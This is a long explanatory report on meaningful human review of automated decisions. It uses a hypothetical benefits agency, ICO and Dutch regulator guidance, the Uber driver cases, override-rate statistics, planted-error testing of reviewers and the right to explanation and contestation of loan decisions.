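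Some evidence supports showing reviewers how certain the system is. *First Impressions* cites a finding that confidence scores help people match their trust to a model's reliability, although better-matched trust doesn't guarantee better decisions. The scores also have to vary between cases. If the benefits agency labelled every recommendation "80% reliable", officers couldn't tell which ones to doubt. Suppose an audit found that 600 of the 1,000 matches by name alone were wrong. The other 9,000 recommendations would then contain 1,400 errors, or about 16%. Officers who saw "60% of matches like this are wrong" on the name-only matches would know to spend more time on those cases.

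The EDPS recommends that systems give reasons for their outputs, but explanations can also mislead reviewers. In an experiment it cites, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and they chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. According to other research the EDPS cites, explanations can reduce automation bias when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain from being right.

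Showing reviewers the source of a figure may be safer than giving them an argument for a conclusion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 online participants were asked to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the mistakes, and participants saw the original table beside each figure. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong cell, but only 31% of mistakes that they could spot only by understanding the rules on what to count. In the benefits agency, showing the payslip next to the claimant's details might therefore help officers notice that it has someone else's name on it. It would probably help less if the system had applied the wrong definition of income.

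### Process: time, authority and support

The AP sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision. It recommends a test before the system goes live to find out how long officers need. But the budget may already have fixed how much time they get. If the benefits agency employs one officer who has 1,500 hours a year for this work, each of the 10,000 recommendations gets an average of nine minutes, even if the procedure calls for more.

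Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the tumour estimates. Wrong switches were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280. But the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points with the countdown, and the weight that experts gave the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Nineteen cases are too few for a firm conclusion about the size of errors, and other research on time pressure has produced mixed results.

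In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who took longer over the whole task caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more correct figures. They were more accurate overall after the researchers adjusted for other differences, though a simple comparison of time and accuracy showed almost no relationship. Officers with longer appointments probably need a useful way to spend the extra time, such as opening the source records.

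Officers also need authority that they can use in practice. The AP gives the example of a manager who sees at once that a monitoring system has linked an alert to the wrong employee, but whom nobody has told how to change anything in the system. In Poland, a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The AP wants organisations to keep checking the quality of officers' work without punishing them for mistakes. That seems right, but officers who expect blame may not believe a written promise that they won't be punished.

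Polish counsellors also had to justify a rejection but not an acceptance. Beck and colleagues tested a similar requirement by making half of their participants supply the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group, and the researchers found no effect on accuracy after allowing for other differences.

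The extra work therefore moved people towards agreement without making them less accurate. But the benefits agency may well care more about wrongful suspensions than wrongful payments, in which case this shift does harm. The agency could ask for reasons for confirmations as well as overrides. At two minutes each, a short reason for all 10,000 decisions would take 333 hours. Asking for one on every override and a random tenth of confirmations would take far less time, but the agency would have to keep officers from knowing in advance which confirmations it will pick. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

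Some officers will doubt a result without being sure enough to override it. *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the AP's summary of replies to its draft, reports suggestions that officers should be able to record disagreement with an algorithm, and that organisations should write down whom to turn to when in doubt. At the benefits agency, an officer might pass a strange match to the data team and leave the payment running until the team replies.

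The AP also recommends a "team in the loop", in which several people share the decision. A benefits officer knows the rules on entitlement but may not understand the model, while an analyst may have the opposite problem. Sharing the work also spreads the emotional burden. These arguments for teams are based on judgement. However, each person may assume that somebody else has checked the record, so the team has to agree who checks what.

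### Governance: training, targets and pay

The AP wants training to cover how the inputs affect the output, how often the system is wrong, and how to reject an output. It cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its assessors so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias.

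Training reviewers on a system's mistakes has more evidence behind it than lecturing them about bias. The EDPS cites research in which seeing a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. It also describes how airport security software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. Officers at the benefits agency rarely get such feedback, but the agency could train them on old cases with known answers and use the same cases to test whether they are paying attention.

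Experience may also help people disagree with the algorithm. Rosbach and colleagues grouped their experts by years of practice and measured reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its figure). Reliance was 0.06 lower with each more experienced group, a difference of about 0.18 between experts with under five years of practice and those with over 15. This is only an association, and a finding about experts assessing tumours may not apply to people reviewing benefits decisions.

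Beck and colleagues found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did, with sceptics more accurate than enthusiasts. This doesn't show that an agency should hire sceptics, because four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, which favours people who reject a lot. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, and at the benefits agency only one recommendation in five is wrong.

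Managers also need training, as some respondents told the AP, because they set the targets. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. More training for staff would have done little while those targets stayed in place, because they already had the power to override the system and understood it well enough to do so.

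Paying people to be accurate is difficult. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people had no chance of winning it, so the result is weak evidence about salaries or promotion. An employer would also need to know the right answer in each case to reward accuracy, which it doesn't need to know to remove a daily quota.

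Checks on officers' work can reward agreement even if pay doesn't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing agreements as well as disagreements, and making sure that overrides don't harm an officer's career when the employer measures throughput. Suppose the benefits agency's officers override 1,350 recommendations, as they would at the Swedish rate, and supervisors examine only those. Nobody would question the other 8,650 decisions unless a claimant appealed, so an officer who wanted to avoid scrutiny would confirm everything. This recommendation is also a judgement, but the reasoning behind it is strong. The AP cautions that monitoring can itself discourage officers from questioning the algorithm, so the agency should explain what the checks are for.

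### The reviewer who sees two earlier answers

A reviewer who opens a disputed file usually finds the algorithm's recommendation and a colleague's confirmation. The colleague may have formed their opinion by reading the recommendation, so the two may not be independent. If the benefits agency's officers confirm everything, their agreement adds no information. If they catch half of the wrong recommendations and never override a good one, the share of suspensions that are wrong falls from 20% to 11% (1,000 out of 9,000).

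Organisations in other fields also have a second person check important decisions, and the EDPS describes two ways to arrange this. In a sequential review, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In a parallel review, both judge the case without knowing the other's answer, so the first judgement can't influence the second. The EDPS considers sequential review well suited to high-stakes administrative work, where there is time for reflection. An ordinary appeal is sequential, but the agency can make it more like a parallel review by withholding parts of the file at the start.

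| | Full file from the start | Neither earlier answer at first, then the full file |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer reads first | The recommendation, and the officer's decision and reasons | The claimant's account and the source records |
| Main advantage | Can quickly see what the officer checked and missed | Forms a view before reading two arguments for suspension |
| Main risk | Looks for reasons to agree | Becomes attached to a first view, or misses a clue that the officer had noted |
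| Time for 350 appeals | 1,050 hours at three hours each | 1,225 hours if the extra step takes 30 minutes |

The agency can withhold the score, the officer's reasons and the officer's name from the reviewer. The review can't be completely blind, because the appeal reveals that an officer suspended the payment, and the reviewer can guess what the system recommended. But the reviewer may find it easier to contradict a colleague without knowing their name, whatever the formal rules on independence.

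Hiding the score doesn't remove the algorithm's influence from the file. If the software has attached a payslip from someone else with the same name, the payslip looks like ordinary evidence, and a reviewer who doesn't know how it got there may trust it more than a reviewer who has seen the whole history. Each record should therefore show from the start where it came from and whether a person or the software linked it to the claimant.

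The reviewer should eventually see the officer's notes and the algorithm's output. The notes may show that a letter went unread, and the details of the match may explain why the same error could happen again next month. Colorado's new act also requires reviewers to understand the main factors behind the output, so they need to see those factors.

When the facts are in dispute, it seems better for reviewers to read the claimant's account before they open the full file. The evidence for this is indirect, because the experiments on anchoring and cognitive forcing tested people making a first decision, not hearing an appeal. The extra 175 hours are a modest addition, and the agency could save some of them by skipping the step when the only question is whether a letter went to the right address. Reviewers should write down their provisional answer before they open the rest of the file, and give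 a reason if they then change it. A document they hadn't seen is a good reason, but if they changed their answer only because the system and the officer both thought otherwise, the claimant has not had a fresh decision.

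## Testing whether the human decides or rubber-stamps

Officers who have enough time, authority and information can still confirm whatever the system recommends while sincerely believing they consider each case. To find out whether they do, someone else has to examine their work, such as a regulator, an auditor or a colleague from another part of the agency. The law gives some guidance on what to look for, but sets no minimum time per case or required rate of disagreement with the system.

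### The UK regulator's criteria

The ICO's draft guidance has five criteria for the meaningful human involvement that keeps a decision from being solely automated. A human should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
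- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The human should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, so spot checks don't count. Designing the system doesn't count either, because it happens before the system scores anybody. The human also has to be involved before the decision takes effect. At the benefits agency, an officer who first reads a file the day after the payment stopped is too late, even if they restore the money that afternoon.

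An inspector can check whether an officer meets the criteria on influence, authority and training by reading job descriptions and training records, and by asking the officer to override a test case on the spot. It is much harder to establish whether the officer assessed a particular claim and considered the relevant data. The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved.

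Binns and Gallo (2019) wrote in *Automated Decision Making*, a blog post for the ICO, that reviewers should weigh a recommendation and not "routinely" apply it. They also thought that automation bias, or a system whose outputs staff can't interpret, could make a process count as solely automated. On that view, it isn't enough to give officers the authority to override an output if they are too influenced by it to do so.

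The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming", so the criteria may change.

A public body that meets the criteria can still lose in court on other grounds. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Samiul Huq, 2026; not the Huq who wrote *A Right to a Human Decision*) examines one such ground, the *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 case. It requires UK public authorities to take reasonable steps to get the information they need before deciding. An official who had reason to doubt a payslip but never opened it might breach that duty.

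### Hiring managers who skip the low scores

The ICO reported in March 2026 on how employers use automated recruitment tools. More than 30 employers took part, and SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) notes that they did so voluntarily. Most believed that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that, in practice, employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

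In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green and lets the manager read their answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though the same manager, using the same tool, gave the green candidates real consideration.

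The candidates whom the tool wrongly marked down most need a human to notice the error, but an inspector who watched the manager assess a few green candidates would have seen nothing wrong. The ICO contrasts this case with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, and can consult their CVs, before deciding. At the benefits agency, officers might carefully read the claims just above the threshold but confirm the highest-scoring claims without reading them.

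The ICO doesn't say how many of the employers fell short, and those that volunteered may not be typical, so the findings don't show how common the problem is. Employers can either consider every candidate properly or accept that some decisions are solely automated and provide the legal safeguards.

Organisations describe their own oversight more favourably. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. The ICO adds that many organisations label their systems "decision support", and infers that solely automated decisions are rare because humans remain involved. Its own recruitment findings cast doubt on that inference, because most of the employers it studied also used that label.

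### The Uber drivers

In a Dutch case, Uber had to back up its claim that humans had decided to permanently close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It told the court that software first looked for signs of fraud and that a specialised team then investigated. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention. EU Law Analysis (2021) highlights how Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements.

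On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber's protocols required the team to analyse facts besides the software's signal. But Uber didn't explain how its staff had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team spoke to blocked drivers before a final decision, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Fountain Court (2023), a barristers' chambers where one member advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

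The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed it. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible.

Uber described the same procedure for all four drivers, so the cases differed in the evidence of what its staff had done. An interview does not prove that the reviewer had an open mind, and an organisation can sometimes show meaningful involvement without an interview. In the ICO's example of the employee who was late for work, the manager only reviews the data. But an organisation that never speaks to the person needs some other record of what its staff considered. The benefits agency needs such a record because its officers normally decide from the file.

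The classification also affected what the drivers could find out. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to information about a system's logic to solely automated decisions. A person may need that information to prove that a decision was solely automated, but can't get the information without first proving it. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give the information to two of the drivers who had won, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU.

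In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber had automatically blocked drivers, temporarily for suspected fraud and either temporarily or permanently for low ratings. The French regulator, the CNIL, received the original complaints, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says Uber has stopped the violations and appealed. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

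### Override rates and error rates

An inspector can start with written questions. In March 2025 the AP asked the Dutch tax authority about the tools it uses to select people for checks. According to the AP's follow-up letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the tax authority had more than 100 such tools, and for some of them no human was involved or the authority didn't know whether one was. The AP accepts that a human isn't always necessary beforehand, for instance if the eventual decision doesn't significantly affect the person. But an organisation that doesn't know whether a human took part can't show that the human's involvement was meaningful.

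The override rate is usually easy to get. Suppose the benefits agency's officers override 100 of the 10,000 recommendations to suspend payment, so they agree with the system 99% of the time. Even if every override is correct, they catch only 5% of the system's 2,000 errors.

The same 99% agreement could be sound if the system were better:

| Wrong recommendations out of 10,000 | Largest share of errors that 100 overrides could catch | Errors missed, at best |
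|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 100% | 0 |
| 500 (5%) | 20% | 400 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 5% | 1,900 |

These are upper limits, because officers could have overridden 100 good recommendations and missed all 100 wrong ones. So an override rate can't be interpreted without an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong.

The agency can estimate the error rate by having experienced staff decide a random sample of confirmed suspensions again from the source records. The staff shouldn't see the score or the officer's reasons, or they may repeat the officer's mistakes. If they review 200 of the 9,900 confirmed suspensions and find 38 wrong, the estimated error rate is 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 25%, or roughly 1,400 to 2,500 wrong suspensions. At an hour per case, the review would take 200 hours. It will still miss errors that don't show up in the records, unless the staff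 also contact the claimants. Appeals can't replace the sample, because the people who appeal are not a random selection.

The inspector can also compare officers. Suppose ten officers share the recommendations equally and at random, and one overrides 64 while the others override four each. Each officer should have received about 200 wrong recommendations, so the tenth officer caught at most 32% of them and the others at most 2%. The gap is far too large to be chance, so a claimant's prospects depend on who opens the file. The gap doesn't prove that the tenth officer is right, so somebody should re-decide those 64 cases too. If officers specialise in different kinds of claim, the inspector has to compare them on similar cases.

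The inspector may learn more by comparing types of case. In the earlier example, 60% of the recommendations based on name-only matches were wrong, compared with about 16% of the rest. Officers who check the records should therefore override the name-only matches much more often. If they override 1% of each group, they probably aren't distinguishing good matches from bad ones.

Override rates can also differ by outcome. An employer could compare how often managers reject green candidates with how often they advance red ones. Managers who reject a fifth of green candidates would have a respectable override rate overall, even if they had never advanced a red one.

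### Time, logs, reasons and interviews

An officer who handles 140 cases in a seven-hour day has three minutes for each. The inspector can judge whether that is enough by timing an experienced officer doing the check properly. If it takes two minutes to compare the payslip with the claimant's details and four to read the letters on file, an officer who finishes in three minutes has not done both.

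An average review time can hide big differences between cases. An officer who spends 15 minutes on each of 20 cases and one minute on each of the other 120 also averages three minutes. The inspector needs to see how the times are spread and which claimants get only a minute. More time isn't proof of better work, though, as the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues suggested.

Access logs can show which records an officer opened before confirming a suspension. If officers opened the payslip beforehand in only 1,500 of the 10,000 cases, they can't have checked whose it was before deciding the other 8,500, unless the main screen displays it.

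Written reasons are most useful if they include something that isn't in the algorithm's output. "High earnings, suspension confirmed" just repeats the recommendation. "Address on payslip matches claim, employer confirmed hours by phone" describes checks that an inspector can verify. The inspector can also search for identical wording across hundreds of files, although simple cases may legitimately have similar reasons.

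Interviews help explain the numbers. The inspector might pick a suspension from the previous week and ask the officer what would have changed their mind, or ask when they last overrode a recommendation and what happened afterwards. Managers are best kept out of the room, since an officer may be confirming everything because a manager discourages overrides. That problem needs a different remedy from an officer trusting the system too much.

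### Planting known errors

Another way to test officers is to give them cases with recommendations known to be wrong, much as airports test screeners with fictional threats. At the benefits agency, a tester could create a claim with a namesake's payslip attached, or with a letter on file explaining the extra earnings, and put it in the queue with real claims.

Suppose one officer receives 40 planted errors over a year and catches 10, a detection rate of 25% with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%. This is good evidence that the officer misses most errors of this kind, but not that they are worse than a colleague who caught 14. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take nearly 300 planted errors. The agency would therefore do better to pool several officers' results and judge the process as a whole.

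The tester also needs to plant cases with correct recommendations, because an officer who overrides everything will catch every error. An officer who overrides 10 of 40 wrong recommendations and 10 of 40 correct ones can't tell them apart.

Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, but the tester can check this by comparing the test results with the officer's ordinary work. An officer who reviews 1,000 real recommendations should see about 200 wrong ones. At a detection rate of 25%, they would correctly override about 50, and even at 14%, 28. If they overrode only 10 all year, the planted errors were probably too obvious or the officer recognised the test.

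Breaking the results down by type of error also helps. If the 40 planted errors were 20 wrong payslips and 20 unread letters, and the officer caught nine payslips and one letter, the agency would know to make the letters more prominent.

The test must not harm real claimants. If the tester altered a real claim and the officer missed the error, the claimant could lose money, so the planted claims should belong to invented people. Copying a real file and changing only the name isn't enough, because other details might still identify the person. The software should block any letters, payment changes or data transfers for these claims, whatever the officer decides. Each invented claimant also needs a phone number that the tester answers, since a conscientious officer may call it.

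Somebody outside the officers' team should keep the list of planted claims and remove those claims from the agency's statistics. At three minutes each, 80 planted cases take four hours of an officer's time, and the agency should allow for this so real claimants don't wait longer. Officers should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. They should hear the result soon afterwards so they can learn from it. Punishing individuals for a low score would be unfair when the interval is so wide, and would give officers a reason to look for the tests instead of the errors.

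### How people can game the measures

Once officers or managers know what an inspector measures, they can improve the figure without improving the decisions.

| Measure | How to game it | How an inspector might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Leave the file open, or disable the "confirm" button for five minutes | The log shows no activity while the file is open |
| Override rate | Set a quota, or count trivial changes to a letter as overrides | Independent staff re-decide a sample of the overrides |
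| Written reasons | Paste stock phrases, or have a language model write a plausible reason for each file | The officer can't explain the reason, or the log shows no such check |
| Access logs | Open every record without reading it | The officer misses errors planted in those records |
| Interviews | Choose or coach the officers | Answers change when the inspector picks the officers and the cases |
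| Planted errors | Plant only obvious errors, or warn colleagues about test files | Officers do much better on planted cases than on real ones |

Override quotas can make decisions worse. Suppose the agency's managers tell officers to raise the override rate from 1% to 5%. If officers override 500 recommendations at random to meet the target, they will correct 100 errors but create 400 new ones. A regulator that set a minimum override rate would encourage the same behaviour.

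### When to treat the process as solely automated

A decision fails the ICO's criteria if no human looked at the case, if officers have no power to change the result, or if they see the case only after the payment has stopped. This is true however well the agency does on the other measures.

In other cases, an inspector needs to combine evidence about how officers work with evidence about the errors they catch. The benefits agency's suspensions would look solely automated if officers spent less time than the check requires, left most payslips unopened, gave reasons that repeated the output, and missed nearly all the errors the payslips would have revealed. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but it would be hard to find one for all four together.

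The two kinds of evidence can conflict. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong and officers confirmed every recommendation without opening a file, few claimants would suffer, but the decisions would still be solely automated because the legal test concerns human involvement, not accuracy. Officers who read every file but missed most of the errors would probably meet the ICO's criteria, although one could cite Binns and Gallo's warning about automation bias to argue otherwise. Whatever the legal answer, the agency would need to redesign the safeguard because it wouldn't be working.

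An inspector doesn't have to reach the same conclusion about every case. Suspensions that officers confirmed without opening the records can be solely automated, like the red candidates' rejections, even if officers considered the others properly. If the agency's records are too poor to separate the two groups, it seems fair to treat all the suspensions as solely automated, because only the agency could have kept better records. The Amsterdam appeal court similarly held Uber's lack of explanation against the company. The ICO's draft only tells organisations that they should keep a record.

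If the agency's suspensions are solely automated, it may still be able to use the system under UK law. It would have to check that it is legally allowed to automate decisions based on any medical evidence in the files, and provide the safeguards from then on. It would also have to decide what to do about the people whose payments it has already stopped, who were never told that they could ask for a human to review the decision.

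## What people must be told to challenge a decision

Offering people a human review does little good if they can't tell what to dispute. For example, a benefits agency might have a payslip on a claimant's file that belongs to someone else with the same name. If the agency tells her only that her income is too high, she will probably send in her own payslips, which it already has. A hurried reviewer may notice that they add up to less than the total on file and conclude that she is hiding a second job.

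Many people don't know they can object. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) mentions a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents in which nearly two in five were unaware of their right to human intervention. Others know their rights but have less information than the decision-maker. The Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) describes online tests for job applicants in which the employer sees more detailed results than the candidate. The AP considers it difficult, if not impossible, for candidates to defend themselves against results they haven't seen.

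### General information and reasons for one decision

According to the ICO's draft guidance, an organisation that has made a solely automated decision about somebody has to explain what happened in that person's case. Repeating general information about how the system treats everybody, which is usually in a privacy notice, isn't enough. After an automated loan decision, for example, the person might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. The explanation should also mention whether data from another organisation influenced the result.

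The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, makes a similar distinction in draft guidelines from April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations should always give a general explanation, usually before the decision, covering the categories of data and the overall weight of each factor. A specific explanation covers the data about one person, the weight of each factor in their case, any intermediate scores, and how these led to the result. The person usually has to ask for the specific explanation, whereas the ICO expects the organisation to provide its reasons. Sending the reasons with the decision seems better, because somebody whose payment has just stopped shouldn't have to spend weeks finding out why. The AP planned to publish a final version of the guidelines later in 2026, according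 to its workshop notice, *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*.

When a case officer confirms a recommendation, the institution has two things to explain. Contestability summarises Kerry Thornhill's comment on the Colorado rules, which separates the factors behind an output from the institution's reasons for acting on it. At the benefits agency, the model might have recommended suspension because earnings rose suddenly, while the officer confirmed it because the total exceeded the legal limit. A claimant could accept one of these reasons and dispute the other. The UK and Dutch explanation duties described here apply only to solely automated decisions, but claimants need the same information when an officer is involved.

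The AP's draft states that a language model's account of its own output isn't a valid explanation, because the model can't examine its own parameters or training. According to PPC Land, the AP also knows of no technique that explains the most opaque models well enough, so it wants organisations to check before deployment whether they will be able to explain the decisions.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

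In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her an explanation, including a score, but it didn't fit the decision because it suggested that her credit was very good.

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives people in this position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The right exists mainly so that they can express their view and contest the decision. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies it, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organisation can't avoid the duty by arguing that its system is too complex. The Court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might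 be enough. If the Austrian court found that the score she received differed from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference too.

A separate GDPR right, the general right of access, lets people check whether their data are accurate. An organisation should respond to both rights together, because a clear account of the calculation won't reveal that one of the inputs was wrong.

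Austrian law generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

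### Recourse and contestation

People can use an explanation to get a better result next time, which researchers call recourse, or to show that this result was wrong, which they call contestation. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as looking forward and contestation as looking back. Recourse presupposes that the decision was correct. The benefits agency wouldn't help the claimant with the namesake by telling her that her payment would resume once she earned less, because the extra earnings aren't hers.

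People also need different facts for each of the two aims. Recourse depends on things a person can change, such as the size of a loan, while contestation often depends on things they can't. PPC Land describes a Finnish man who asked why a system had refused him a loan and learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish. He could hardly act on that information before his next application, but it was strong evidence of discrimination.

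Huang and Grote point out that contestation sets the person affected against the organisation, because the organisation may prefer that nobody finds its mistake. If it chooses which explanation to give, it can pick one that doesn't reveal the mistake. For example, it could truthfully tell a job applicant that another year of experience would have secured an interview, without mentioning that being white would have too.

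### What makes a decision wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define two ways in which a decision can be wrong by the decision-maker's own standards. Take a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay. Let *y* be 1 if an applicant would repay and 0 if not. The bank can't observe *y* when it decides, so it relies on facts about the applicant, *x*, such as income and debts. The probability that somebody with those facts will repay is

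p(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

The bank also chooses a threshold, τ, and lends only if the probability is above it. But the bank doesn't know p exactly, so it uses a model's estimate, p̂. It may not have the correct facts either, only the data on file, x̃. This gives three decisions, where 1 means approve and 0 means refuse:

| Decision | Symbol | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| What the truth would justify | d* | y |
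| What the correct facts would justify | d(x) | 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 |
| What the bank actually does | d̂(x̃) | 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 |

Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "normatively contestable" if it differs from d*, the right decision given what would actually happen, and "epistemically contestable" if it differs from d(x), the decision the rule gives on the correct facts. Suppose a bank lends only to applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and the correct facts, identical for 100 applicants, give each a 72% chance. The bank refuses all 100, although 72 of them would have repaid. Those 72 refusals are normatively contestable, but none is epistemically contestable, because the bank applied its rule correctly to what it could know.

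These definitions take the bank's aims and its threshold as given. An applicant might also object that 80% is too strict or that the model discriminates. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on these ethical grounds, but don't analyse such objections.

### Why common explanations fall short

Software that explains a model typically changes the inputs and observes how the output responds. This describes how the model behaves but gives no independent information about the true probability of the outcome it predicts. To find an error, the applicant has to notice that the model's behaviour conflicts with common sense.

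Freiesleben and colleagues show that such a conflict doesn't prove a refusal was wrong, using a model they trained on 800 German credit records. They looked for counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an application that would reverse the decision. The model refused one applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved a loan of 1,382. It makes no sense that asking for 38 more should help. If two such similar applications deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal.

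Another method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the system's outputs for similar inputs to estimate which factors push the result up or down. For the same applicant, LIME's estimates also showed that requesting a larger loan improved the chances of approval. If larger loans are riskier, the model's probabilities must be wrong for some similar applications. This is an even weaker finding, because a probability can be wrong without changing anyone's result. For example, a model that estimates 95% when the true probability is 90% still approves the loan.

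A third method, Anchors, looks for a rule that almost always determines the result for similar people. A simpler model in the same study refused everyone who had a certain type of current-account record and wanted a loan of more than 31 months. An applicant might think that good savings should outweigh these conditions. If the applicant is right, the model misjudges some people who meet both conditions, but not necessarily this applicant.

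The researchers deliberately let the first model fit its training data too closely. It was right only 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A better model would probably behave less oddly, but the logical point doesn't depend on the model's quality, and nearly every model makes some mistakes.

Counterfactuals are more useful for proving discrimination, because the law may prohibit using a factor whether or not it predicts anything. Even then, a counterfactual may not be enough. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, whose case concerned employers' use of personality tests. A counterfactual could have shown that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to show that his illness affected the result and was irrelevant to the job.

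### One loan refusal and three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify overturning a decision: incorrect data, conflicting predictions from equally good models, and relevant facts that the system ignored. An invented loan application shows how each works. The bank lends if the estimated chance of repayment is above 80%. The applicant earns €2,500 a month, and her file shows debt payments of €1,150, or 46% of her income. For somebody in her circumstances, the model's estimate is

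p̂ = 0.95 − 0.5 × (debt payments ÷ income)

This comes to 0.95 − 0.23 = 0.72, so the bank refuses the loan.

**Incorrect data.** Suppose €500 of the recorded payments are for a car loan that she finished repaying last year. Her real payments are €650, or 26% of her income, and the estimate rises to 0.82. The bank should now approve the loan, unless it is willing to argue that its own model is unreliable. But if the wrong entry had been €200, the corrected estimate would have been 0.76, and the bank would still have refused. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to see the data about them and run the model with corrected values.

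**Conflicting models.** Now suppose that the €1,150 is correct. The bank's developers could have built many other models from the same data, for instance by starting the training from different random numbers. Such models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Imagine that the bank trains 100 of them, and that 60 would refuse this applicant and 40 would approve her. If approval is correct, 60% of the models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 40% are. So the chance that a model picked at random gets her case wrong is at least

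min(0.60, 0.40) = 0.40

This should worry a bank that issued a flat refusal, but it doesn't show that she deserves the loan. The lower bound can never exceed 50%, so by itself it can't establish that a decision is more likely wrong than right. It also assumes the bank picked its model at random. If 90 of the 100 models approved her, the bound would be only 10%, yet the bank would struggle to justify relying on one of the ten that refused. And if all 100 agreed, they could still all be wrong in the same way, because they were trained on the same data. The evidence seems better suited to identifying cases that need careful human review than to reversing decisions automatically.

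**Facts the system didn't use.** Finally, suppose the data and the model are both correct, so 72 of every 100 applicants like her would repay. She sends the bank proof that she has paid her rent on time for five years, which the model doesn't use. If 60 of the 72 who would repay could show the same, but only 12 of the 28 who wouldn't, her chance of repaying is 60 ÷ (60 + 12), or 83%. The rent record makes the refusal wrong, even though it was right on the facts the bank had considered. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence.

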